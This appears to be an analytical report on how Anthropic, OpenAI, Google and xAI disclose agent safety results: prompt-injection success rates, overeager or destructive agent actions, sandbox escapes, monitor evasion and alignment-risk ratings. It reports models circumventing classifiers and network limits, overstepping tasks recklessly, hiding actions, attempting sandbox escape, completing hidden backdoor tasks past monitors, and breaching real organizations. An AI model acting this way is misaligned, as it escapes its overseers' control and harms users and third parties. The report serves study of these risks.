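| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Attackers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and in 63% of environments. VentureBeat's headline about the model used the lower figure, rounded to 31 percent. Neither figure is the success rate for an ordinary user of Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the test, because Cowork always has the probes on. The figures are more relevant to a company that builds its own browser agent on the model without comparable filters.

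With auto mode on, the 0.08% for Opus 4.8 is one successful attempt out of 1,290. Reports when the model was released in May gave a higher rate of 0.5%. That figure must also be a share of attempts, because even one environment out of 129 would be 0.8%. Anthropic may have improved its safeguards between May and July, or the two figures may cover different safeguards.

Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 all scored zero with auto mode on, and attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in only one environment. Opus 5's zero is therefore mainly a result of the safeguards, although The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treated it as a breakthrough. Opus 5's own progress shows in the drop from 31.5% to 3.70% with the safeguards off. A zero in 129 environments is also compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar environments. The rate could be higher still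 against attackers who had practiced on auto mode, and Anthropic does not say whether its red teamers had.

Safeguards help less on other surfaces, where Anthropic tested the probes without the classifier. For Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, the probes cut the share of successful attempts by 70% in coding, from 7.03% to 2.09%, but by only 28% in computer use, from 7.14% to 5.11%. Even with the probes, attackers given 200 tries succeeded in 8 of the 14 computer-use scenarios, compared with 7 without them, a difference that is probably due to chance.

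The probes' effect also varies by model. In coding, they reduced the success rate of attacks against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%. For Mythos 5, the rate fell only slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded rose from 8 to 11.

Stronger protection can also make an agent less useful. With the updated safeguards in the February card, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in about 3 of 389 browser scenarios, compared with 1 under the old safeguards, but the updated safeguards raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use. The trade looks reasonable, because a difference of two scenarios could easily be chance and users would notice the drop in false alarms.

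In testing, Anthropic found two cases in which early versions of Opus 4.5 left out important information, which the company thought was most likely a side effect of its work against prompt injection. In one case, the model didn't mention a fictional note it had found, in which an earlier copy of the model explained how to smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. A model that learns not to act on suspicious text may also learn not to report it, even when the user would want to know.

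### When extended thinking made models more vulnerable

On ART, attackers given 100 tries succeeded against Opus 4.6 more often with extended thinking (21.7%) than without it (14.8%). Anthropic wrote that extended thinking had made its previous models more robust and that it had not seen this reversal in its other tests of Opus 4.6. The ART test had only 19 scenarios, so the gap amounts to little more than one scenario and could be due to chance.

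Other results show that the reversal was not unique to Opus 4.6:

| Model and test (share of attempts) | With extended thinking | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, computer use, original Shade | 14.2% | 28.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5, computer use, stronger Shade | 41.8% | 19.0% |
| Opus 4.5, browser, Feb 2026 | 6.40% | 5.06% |
| Opus 4.8, browser, Jul 2026 | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.8, coding, Jul 2026 | 7.03% | 17.44% |
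| Sonnet 5, computer use, Jul 2026 | 2.25% | 6.04% |

Turning on thinking halved Sonnet 4.5's prompt-injection rate against the original computer-use attacker but more than doubled it against the stronger one. With thinking on, Opus 4.8 was safer when it wrote code but less safe when it browsed the web. These differences are too large for a developer to assume that either setting is safer, and a card that reports only one may leave out the worse result.

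### Newer models that did worse

Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, was much less resistant to browser attacks than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, had appeared to be. In April, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, attackers succeeded against Mythos Preview in 1 of 148 environments with safeguards off. In July, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 in 71 of 129 environments, or 55%. The environments changed between the two tests, so part of the increase may be due to a harder test. But attackers succeeded against Sonnet 5 in only 9 of the same 129 environments, which shows that a model could resist most of these attacks.

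Anthropic's June card for Mythos 5 called the model's resistance to attacks on agents broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. On coding and computer use, Mythos 5 scored between those two models. It did better than Opus 4.8 on both in the July card, so Mythos Preview was presumably the best of the three, and Mythos 5 would be a step backward from it on these tests as well. The summary also highlighted a record low rate on Gray Swan's benchmark.

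Models could rank differently from one test to another. On Gray Swan's IPI test, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 2.6% of the time against Mythos 5 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. On the browser test with safeguards off, the share of attempts that succeeded was about 30 times as high against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5. A company choosing between the two for a browser agent based only on the Gray Swan result would have picked the model that did worse on the browser test.

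Opus 5 came out after Sonnet 5 but did slightly worse on some tests. In the browser test with extended thinking, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, about four times Sonnet 5's 0.93%. The number of environments where at least one attempt succeeded was similar, at 11 for Opus 5 and 9 for Sonnet 5. In those environments, about four in ten attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, whereas most of Sonnet 5's had only one successful attempt. In the coding test, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 13 of 40 scenarios and against Sonnet 5 in 7, a difference that could be due to chance.

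Resistance to attacks may also have declined in the coding tests. Shade's attacks succeeded in none of the scenarios against Opus 4.6 in February, but in 23 of 40 against Opus 4.8 in July. Shade had trained against a newer set of models by then, so it may have become a better attacker. Anthropic didn't include Opus 4.6 in the July table, so readers can't tell whether the attacker improved or the model got worse.

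In September, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in its system card. It also warned that Opus 5.5 was more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings.

### Other developers' models on Gray Swan's tests

In November 2025, The Decoder reported attack success rates on the ART test as high as 92% against models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, compared with 63% against Opus 4.5. The July 2026 system card for Opus 5 has a wider comparison on the IPI test, with extended thinking on for every model.

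| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Attackers succeeded more often with one attempt against Sol (3.1%) than with 15 against Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested other companies' models through public services that may include them. Any bias from safeguards would favor Anthropic's competitors. However, Anthropic did help build the benchmark and publish the comparison, so an independent run would be more convincing.

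The benchmark dates from the first quarter of 2026, before the release of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so nobody had designed its attacks around those models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the competition's targets, and Anthropic warns that its score is not directly comparable because some of the attacks may work especially well against it. New models therefore have an advantage over the competition's targets, but the comparison between Opus 5 and Sol is still fair in this respect.

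The near tie between GPT-5.5 and Sol is surprising because OpenAI reported large gains on its own tests after training Sol on GPT-Red's attacks. On human-written attacks, the rate fell only from 20.8% to 20.0%, a difference of less than a quarter of one scenario. The training may therefore have helped mainly against attacks like GPT-Red's. Differences in the services or settings Anthropic tested could also have hidden some improvement.

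The two companies' results also rank the GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders. Luna did best and Sol worst against GPT-Red's indirect attacks, and the order was reversed on IPI. Both rankings could be correct, because the attacks differ and Anthropic's figures allow 15 attempts while OpenAI's count only one.

OpenAI's 8.5% for Astra is the closest available check on Anthropic's rates, but it is weak evidence that the two companies' measurements agree. OpenAI found Sol less robust than Astra on the same attacks, and Anthropic's 20.0% for Sol is consistent with that ranking, but any rate above 8.5% would be too. Both companies' tests allowed 15 tries, which suggests that they used the same benchmark. Even so, Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% come from different system cards, and the gap could partly reflect differences in settings, safeguards or the choice of attacks.

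## Anthropic's reports of overeager and destructive behavior

Agents also exceed their instructions when nobody is attacking them with prompt injections. OpenAI published a score for avoiding destructive actions under the same name from November 2025 to July 2026, but Anthropic's system cards have no series that long under one name. Their evidence comes from incidents during Anthropic's own use of its models, audits in which one model tests another, and dedicated tests that often change or disappear between releases.

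### What each kind of evidence can show

Anthropic's employees use new models before customers do, and when an agent does something alarming, the company sometimes describes the case in the model's system card. These accounts show that the behavior can happen in real work, and often how it came about, but readers can't tell from them how common it is, because Anthropic chooses which cases to publish and a heavily used model will produce more of them.

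Monitoring lets developers measure how often incidents occur. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 5, in internal use, had occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to access a service illegitimately. These attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task and occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, about the same rate as for Mythos 5. A completion is usually a single model response, and an agent may need dozens for one task. If a task takes 50 completions, 0.01% per completion is about 0.5% per task. The figure therefore can't be compared with OpenAI's estimate, from replayed sessions, that GPT-5.6 Sol drew a severe flag in 0.135% of tasks.

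In an automated behavioral audit, a model called the auditor invents a situation and probes how the model under test behaves. Another model then scores the transcript for a list of behaviors. For example, the auditor might pose as a hurried programmer, give the agent a password for a test server, and see whether the agent tries it on the live server. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page that summarizes its system cards, describes about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026). A model reviewed the sessions for eight kinds of misleading behavior, and Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven.

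An audit can cover many more situations than people could write by hand, but its scores are hard to interpret on their own because Anthropic scores each behavior even in sessions where it is unlikely to come up. Anthropic recommends using the scores mainly to compare models. For example, if a model could delete data in only 100 of 4,100 sessions and did so in 20 of them, its overall rate would be about 0.5%, even though it deleted data in 20% of the sessions where it could.

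A dedicated test uses scenarios designed to measure one kind of failure, such as deleting files without permission. Comparing models on such a test within the same system card gives the best evidence of change, but only for the situations the test covers.

### From "high-agency" to "overly agentic"

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described what the company called high-agency behavior. In scenarios where the user was involved in serious wrongdoing, the model had a command line, and the system prompt told it to take initiative, Opus 4 frequently locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. Here the model exceeded its instructions by acting against the user, whereas the later cards deal more with agents that go too far in trying to do what the user asked.

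Anthropic also tested models in three families of contrived scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. By October 2025, it had stopped publishing full results. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation from the Claude Haiku 4.5 card. Haiku 4.5, like Sonnet 4.5 before it, often said it suspected a test in all three families. Because the suite consisted of many variants of the same three stories, Anthropic expected that the model also suspected a test when it didn't say so. Withholding the results was reasonable, since a low rate of misbehavior could have given false reassurance, but it meant readers could no longer compare results across releases. The Opus 4.6 card lists "agentic misalignment evaluations" again, this time among experiments that suppress the model's internal signs of recognizing a test.

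In November 2025, Anthropic called Opus 4.5 its best-aligned frontier model yet and probably the best-aligned in the industry. The Opus 4.5 system card has a long section on the audit of the model but none on overeager actions or on reports from internal use. The Opus 4.6 card, from February 2026, has sections on both. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without first asking the user's permission, but that its overall rate of misaligned behavior was comparable to that of Opus 4.5.

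The abstract of the Opus 4.6 system card mentions an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings", while the introduction describes the problem in both coding and computer use. A programmer who read only the abstract could have concluded that the warning did not apply to coding agents.

The names of the tests and where they appear in the cards have continued to change. The table is based on the section headings of three cards, so a test marked as having no section may still appear under another heading.

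| Subject | Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | Opus 5, Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from use before release | No section | Internal and external pilot use | Informal reports and internal monitoring |
| Automated audit | Included | Included, with a pilot study of computer use | Included, regrouped by theme |
| Overeager actions | No section | "Overly agentic behavior" in computer use | Audit category for concerning behavior at the model's own initiative |
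| Reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) | Own section | Own section | No section |
| Sabotage of Anthropic's code | Own section | Own section | No section |
| Ability to sabotage or evade safeguards | Two tests | Included | Two tests, one of them new |
| Malicious use of agents | Agentic coding, Claude Code, computer use | Same three | Claude Code, computer use, influence campaigns |

Between February and July, overeager behavior went from having its own section to being a category within the audit. Opus 5 may be less overeager than Opus 4.6, but the headings don't list a shared test that would show this. Anthropic's June card for Sonnet 5 has the same headings for the audit and malicious use as the Opus 5 card, so the format was stable over those few weeks.

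### Mythos Preview's reckless actions

The best-known incidents come from the card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026. A forum post, *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, reproduces a passage in which the company describes the model's reliability and alignment as unprecedented. Anthropic had therefore begun to give it wider access than earlier models and to check on it less often. But on the rare occasions when the model failed, it took what Anthropic called reckless, excessive measures to complete difficult tasks. In rare cases, earlier versions of the model also seemed to hide what they had done.

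Anthropic had tried to catch such problems before its employees began using the model. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card's alignment chapter, describes a new 24-hour testing period in which a team ran about 12 lines of assessment in parallel. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but it missed the most concerning behavior, which emerged only in monitored internal use. Even for the final model, the most common theme in employees' feedback was overeager persistence, in which the agent met an obstacle and kept trying when it should have called in a person.

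Tests miss some behavior that appears in ordinary use, partly because it is rare. If a model does something reckless in one session out of 10,000, an audit of 4,100 similar sessions has about a two-in-three chance of missing it. Auditors can improve the odds by tempting the model to misbehave, but only in ways that someone has thought of. Employees use the model in situations that nobody planned, so their feedback is useful even though it doesn't show how often the behavior occurs.

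*Overview*, from the same wiki as *Section 4a*, puts Mythos Preview's rate of destructive actions at 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier, which suggests a large improvement. A rate that rounds to 0.8% requires at least 118 runs. Even with only 118, the true rate would probably be below 5%, so chance could not explain the difference if both models took the same test. The result is compatible with the incidents, because a model can become much more careful in familiar situations and still do something extreme when it gets stuck.

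A model that behaves better on average can also pose more total risk. Suppose an older model handles 1,000 unsupervised tasks a day and makes a serious mistake in one of them. Its successor makes a serious mistake once in 5,000 tasks, but people trust it more and give it 20,000 a day. The successor then makes four serious mistakes a day instead of one, even though its rate per task is five times lower. Its mistakes may also be worse, because it is more skilled and has wider access. *Overview* describes this as the central paradox of the card, since Mythos Preview was both the best-aligned model Anthropic had made and the one that posed the greatest alignment risk.

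### What the audits found in later models

Audit results for several models Anthropic released from April to September 2026 don't form a simple trend. In June, Anthropic called Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in behavioral tests. It reported less risky behavior on the model's own initiative for Sonnet 5 than for Sonnet 4.6. In July, it called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic acknowledged in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the successor to Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 5.

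The Transparency Hub gives a more favorable impression of Mythos 5.1, and its summary omits that the model did slightly worse than Opus 5 on the audit as a whole. The summary highlights that the audit found the model somewhat more honest than previous releases, less prone to invent the contents of files, and less likely to claim it had finished unfinished work. These improvements are real and matter to anyone who relies on an agent's account of what it did.

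The Mythos 5 card also reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the model compromised AI safety research tasks about seven times as often as earlier models. Anthropic's overall verdict of "roughly comparable" could still be accurate, because the audit covers many behaviors and a sharp rise in one can barely change the total. The multiple alone also doesn't show how common the behavior is, since a sevenfold increase could be from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 5% to 35%. Still, the finding is a reason to read the outside testers' results separately from the developer's summary.

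The audits have changed between releases. Anthropic added a pilot study of computer use for Opus 4.6, and by Opus 5 it had regrouped the results by theme. For Opus 5.5, the audit also tracked behaviors linked to recent cybersecurity incidents at Anthropic and other developers. Testing for failures that have happened in practice is reasonable, but an overall score that includes new behaviors measures something different from the old one. Comparisons between the audits from November 2025 and September 2026 are therefore unreliable, even if Anthropic called both models well aligned.

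Anthropic reduces this problem by showing other recent models beside each new one. In the Hub's summaries of Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, however, it does not name the auditor or the grader, or state whether it retested the older models or reused their scores. A change of auditor could matter a great deal, because a more capable auditor builds more convincing situations and presses harder, so a model could score worse without behaving worse. An auditor also responds to what the model does, so two models may face different conversations even when the auditor's instructions are identical. Averaging over thousands of sessions can even out that variation, but it can't correct for a change of auditor.

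Two of Anthropic's measurements disagreed about how often Opus 4.8 voices suspicion that it is being tested. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by thezvi, reports that the model did so more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos in one measurement, but that results from Petri, an open-source auditing tool, showed the opposite. Anthropic appeared confident that the Petri result was wrong. Whichever result is right, the choice of audit can reverse the order of two models.

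*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the models used to evaluate Opus 4.8 come largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. If Claude models tend to assume that permission to delete one temporary folder covers similar folders, a Claude grader may see nothing wrong when an agent deletes them all. The critique argues that some of the conclusions are more confident than the methods justify, but does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Having people or another company's model grade a sample of the transcripts would show how serious this problem is.

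### The sandbox test for Opus 5.5

Anthropic reported a dedicated test of whether Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, would try to leave its sandbox without authorization. A Claude model built each scenario and probed Opus 5.5's behavior. The scenarios drew on real deployments, capability tests and training environments, and each tempted the model to violate a boundary on its own initiative.

Opus 5.5 attempted to cross a boundary in 1.5% of cases. Anthropic reported all of these attempts as low severity because the model only read material behind a weak barrier, went no further when it met a stronger one, and clearly reported what it had done. These details are useful because an agent does less harm by reading a file it shouldn't and admitting it than by changing the file and keeping quiet. The Hub's summary does not give the number of cases or identify who assigned the ratings.

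Anthropic attributes the low rate largely to recent changes in training. Help Net Security's figures from the later Mythos 5.2 test fall from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.3% for Opus 5.5, which supports this explanation. But some scenarios in the Opus 5.5 test came from training environments. If Anthropic had taught the model to respect boundaries in those same environments, the low rate may partly reflect familiarity with them, and the rate could be higher in unfamiliar ones.

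Opus 5.5 therefore has two published escape rates, 1.5% on one test and 3.3% on the Mythos 5.2 test. Most scenarios in the Mythos 5.2 test could be solved only by escaping, which gave the model a stronger reason to try, and the two tests may also define an escape differently, so the higher rate does not show that the model got worse. Mythos 5.2 escaped at almost the same rate as Opus 5.5 on the shared test, 3.1%. Comparing that figure with the 1.5% for Opus 5.5 would wrongly suggest that the newer model was twice as likely to escape.

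### Hidden tasks and malicious requests

Anthropic also tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task, such as planting a backdoor in a computer system, while it does an assigned job and an automated monitor checks its actions. This test mainly measures whether the model can evade the monitor when told to. Success doesn't show that it would do so in ordinary work.

In the Hub's summary of Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that monitors almost always caught the model when they could read its reasoning, as the company's monitors can in practice. The summary does not give the result with the reasoning hidden, which appears as a comparison in the summary for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October. On one test with reasoning hidden, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time and Haiku 5.5 6%. The higher figure would matter to a customer whose monitor sees only actions, or if later models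 stopped revealing their plans in their reasoning.

Haiku 5.5's rate is lower for two reasons, which the score combines. The model often declined the side task, which suggests better behavior. When it did attempt the task, the monitor usually caught it, which suggests less skill. A future Haiku could score higher because it is more capable, more willing to attempt the side task, or both.

The tests of malicious use, which measure whether an agent refuses a user who wants to do harm, have changed less. The cards for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 all include the Claude Code and computer-use tests, although a separate test of agentic coding disappeared and one on influence campaigns was added. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic used 61 prohibited coding requests, each run ten times, and 112 harmful computer tasks.

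| Model | Harmful coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

Haiku 5.5 clearly improved on Haiku 4.5. It also helped with more of the permitted security requests (98.9%, up from 88.7%), so it did not simply refuse more of everything. Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 differ by only six runs out of 610 on coding. A model that refuses often can still go beyond its instructions on legitimate work. Mythos 5.1 refused most often on both tests, yet it reached outside its sandbox about six times as often as Opus 5.5 in the test reported with Mythos 5.2.

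### The alignment-risk rating

Since the spring of 2026, Anthropic has summarized part of its evidence in a rating of alignment risk, the risk of catastrophic harm from a model that acts in ways the company did not intend. The rating concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can pursue goals and conceal their actions. It is much broader than a test score but further removed from everyday use, so an agent wiping a customer's laptop would hardly affect it.

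| Published | Model or document | Rating | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low | Higher than for previous models |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Very low | Unchanged since Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low | The summary at first gave "low" |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Very low | Higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Very low | No new concerning properties |
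| August 2026 | Risk Report | Low | Less certainty after incidents |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Low | |
| October 2026 | Haiku 5.5 | Low | |

The rating for Mythos Preview came from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published separately alongside the card. Three days later, Anthropic clarified that certain paragraphs covered only risks from failures like those already seen in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks. It also clarified that red teamers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that the model's greater ability to do research and engineering on its own makes it harder to monitor and test. A "very low" rating for a more capable model may therefore be less certain than the same rating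 for a weaker one.

In August, Anthropic raised the rating in its Risk Report, a periodic assessment of all its models together, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. On July 30, six days after the Opus 5 card appeared, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations that dated back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one used only internally. Mythos 5 had placed a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems.

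The breaches concern the reliability of the tests as well as the behavior of the models. An evaluation is supposed to let a model attempt dangerous things without doing damage, but in these cases the setup failed and the models acted against real targets. Anthropic had rated Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 as "very low" risk in their system cards, so in August it was correcting its view of models it had already released.

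The standard of comparison changed between Opus 5's July card, which rates the risk "very low," and Opus 5.5's September card, which rates it "low." The different ratings therefore don't by themselves indicate a decline in safety, and Anthropic does not believe that Opus 5.5 raises the risk beyond the August assessment. A reader has to apply the August rating to both models before comparing them.

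The summary of the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 originally rated alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section rated it "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25 to match the detailed section. The rating rose to "low" in August, so anyone who had relied on the original summary would have seen no change.

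## What Google, xAI, Meta and other developers disclose about agents

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published prompt injection rates from August 2025 to April 2026. The rate for its newest model then reached 33%, and xAI left the test out of its cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. Google's card for Gemini 3 Flash compares content safety with an earlier model in words, without a rate. These two styles leave opposite gaps: xAI gave rates without the previous model's score beside them, and Google gave a direction without a rate. To judge a new release, a customer needs both.

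### Google's relative comparisons

Google spreads its safety reporting across several kinds of document. Each release has a model card, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) refers readers to a separate technical report for more detail. Severe risks have their own reports. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) introduced a white paper on prompt injection in May 2025. The post uses an agent that summarizes emails as its example and calls Gemini 2.5 "our most secure model family to date". A month later, Google (2025) described layers of defense for Gemini in its app and in Workspace, the company's office software. These include red teaming and adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacks so that it learns to resist them.

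"Most secure to date" compares a model with its predecessors but doesn't show how often attacks succeed. Suppose a developer announces that its new email agent fails half as often as the old one. If the old agent obeyed 40% of malicious emails, the new one obeys 20%, and a customer who receives 1,000 such emails goes from 400 breaches to 200. If the old agent obeyed 0.4%, the customer goes from four breaches to two. An agent that obeys 20% of malicious emails is still unsafe to leave alone with an inbox, while one that obeys 0.2% may be good enough for many jobs. The drop from four to two is also weaker evidence of improvement, because a difference that small in 1,000 trials could easily be luck, while a drop from 400 to 200 almost certainly is not.

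Percentage changes can also be ambiguous. If a developer reports that a 20% failure rate "falls by 2%", the new rate could be 18%, if the developer means percentage points, or 19.6%, if it means 2% of the old rate. Stating the new rate as well would make the meaning clear.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports "similar or improved safety performance" relative to Gemini 2.5 Flash on content safety, which concerns harmful text and images more than the actions of agents. This is vaguer than a percentage, since it could describe anything from a small decline to the end of all failures. If the failure rate rose by a tenth at each of three releases, every card could call the result similar to the one before, even though the rate would have grown by a third overall. A relative comparison does have the advantage of requiring the developer to consider the old and new models together,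 which xAI's prompt injection scores do not.

Google DeepMind's newer model cards also refer readers to older ones. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* cites the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for known limitations and the approach to evaluation, which suggests that the method stayed largely the same. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), published in August, refers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the model's architecture, and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* refers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for more on limitations. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* recommends the model for agentic workflows, coding and business processes that last several weeks, but its paragraph on limitations mentions hallucinations, jailbreaks and occasional slowness. A company planning to let an agent work for weeks would also want to know how often it oversteps its instructions.

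The separate reports on severe risks follow Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four risk domains: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. The framework also takes an "exploratory approach" to misalignment. Like Anthropic's alignment-risk rating, it concerns severe harm, not everyday accidents.

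For Gemini 3 Flash, Google DeepMind relied on the results for the more capable Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached none of the framework's critical capability levels. This is reasonable for a capability threshold, since a weaker model is unlikely to cross a line that a stronger one did not reach. Smaller models still need their own tests of everyday agent safety, because they can do worse on it than more capable models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did worse than the more capable Sol both on overwriting data and on Gray Swan's prompt injections.

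### Two public benchmarks in xAI's cards

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported at the time. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date August 20. It acknowledges that earlier Grok models were willing to help with serious crimes and susceptible to hijacking through injected instructions, and it reports scores on two public benchmarks that test agents for these faults.

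AgentDojo tests prompt injection. The agent gets an ordinary task and a set of tools, and an attacker tries to divert it to a harmful task, such as sending an email or leaking private data. In one sample task from Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentDojo*, the user asks how long they have to get to lunch with Sarah. An attacker might add a line to the calendar entry telling the agent to forward the user's contacts to a stranger.

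AgentHarm measures misuse, in which the user asks the agent to carry out fraud, cybercrime or harassment. xAI reports how often the model complies without a jailbreak. Misuse is separate from destructive actions, overeager behavior and prompt injection, but xAI reported its AgentHarm results in the same cards as its AgentDojo results.

| Model (lower is safer) | Card | AgentDojo | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
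| Grok 4 | Aug 2025 | 2% | 14% |
| Grok 4.1, without thinking | Nov 2025 | 1% | 4% |
| Grok 4.1, with thinking | Nov 2025 | 5% | 14% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | Apr 2026 | 33% | 30% |
| Grok 4.5 | Jul 2026 | not given | not given |
| Grok 4.6 | Aug 2026 | not given | not given |

The table leaves out two cheaper models from 2025, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast. OpenAI began publishing prompt injection rates in January 2025 and xAI in August 2025, although VentureBeat wrote in 2026 that prompt injection had long been a risk "no one quantified".

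Grok 4's scores include the effect of a protective system prompt, so they describe the product more than the model. xAI put its refusal policy into the prompt and found that the model accepted fewer harmful agent tasks as a result. It also reported that Grok 4 resisted prompt injections "with the mitigation", but gave no rate without it. Many customers get such a prompt as part of the product. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the version for outside developers always begins with a fixed reminder of the safety policy, and xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) says that a customer's own instructions come after the safety prompt and don't replace it.

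In the August card, xAI attributed much of the model's resistance to jailbreaks to its ability to reason about its policy. Three months later, the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gave results for two versions, one that reasons before it answers and one that responds directly. The reasoning version did worse on both benchmarks. Anthropic also found in some of its tests that models did worse when they reasoned first. One possible reason is that thinking longer makes a model better at completing any task, including the attacker's.

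The November card also shows how a test can change under the same name. xAI had described its test of harmful chat requests as covering six languages, but discovered that it had run only the English prompts for its earlier cards. Grok 4 had answered 0% of the harmful requests. With all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 7% with thinking and 5% without. xAI warned that the new results were not directly comparable with the old ones. Without that warning, the increase would have looked like a clear decline in safety, though part or all of it could have come from correcting the mistake.

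### The jump to 33%

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, reports that a third of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. The rate had been 5% for Grok 4.1 with thinking and 2% for Grok 4. Chance cannot explain this, since even 50 runs per model would be enough to separate 5% from 33%. The rise on AgentHarm, from 14% to 30%, would also need only about 50 runs per model to pass the usual 95% test.

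The April card does not mention either increase, and it gives no earlier model's score on these benchmarks. In it, xAI repeats its November conclusions that safety training can "greatly improve the adversarial robustness of our system" and that the model refuses most AgentHarm requests. The second conclusion was true both times, but the November model accepted 14% of harmful tasks and the April model accepted 30%. The April card adds that, with its safeguards, Grok 4.20 does not pose significantly more risk than earlier generations.

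There are at least three possible causes. First, xAI may have tested Grok 4.20 without the protective prompt. The August and November cards state that the production prompt or its safety instructions were in place, but the April card does not. Second, xAI may have used stronger attacks. AgentDojo lets testers try different attacks and defenses, and none of the cards identifies the attack used. Third, Grok 4.20 may actually be easier to hijack. xAI reports that the model follows system prompts more closely than its predecessors and that this also makes it more vulnerable to system prompts that encourage misuse. A model trained to follow instructions more closely might also be more likely to follow an attacker's.

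xAI could have narrowed this down by running Grok 4.1 again under the April conditions. It still had the older models available, because the same card compares Grok 4.20 with Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 in an automated audit based on Petri. For each behavior, xAI reports how often it appears in the scenarios designed to elicit it.

| Behavior in the audit | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
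| Helps with misuse as an agent | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| The same, when the system prompt encourages it | 16% | 20% | 32% |
| Acts against the user | 23% | 22% | 14% |
| Acts against xAI | 12% | 12% | 4% |

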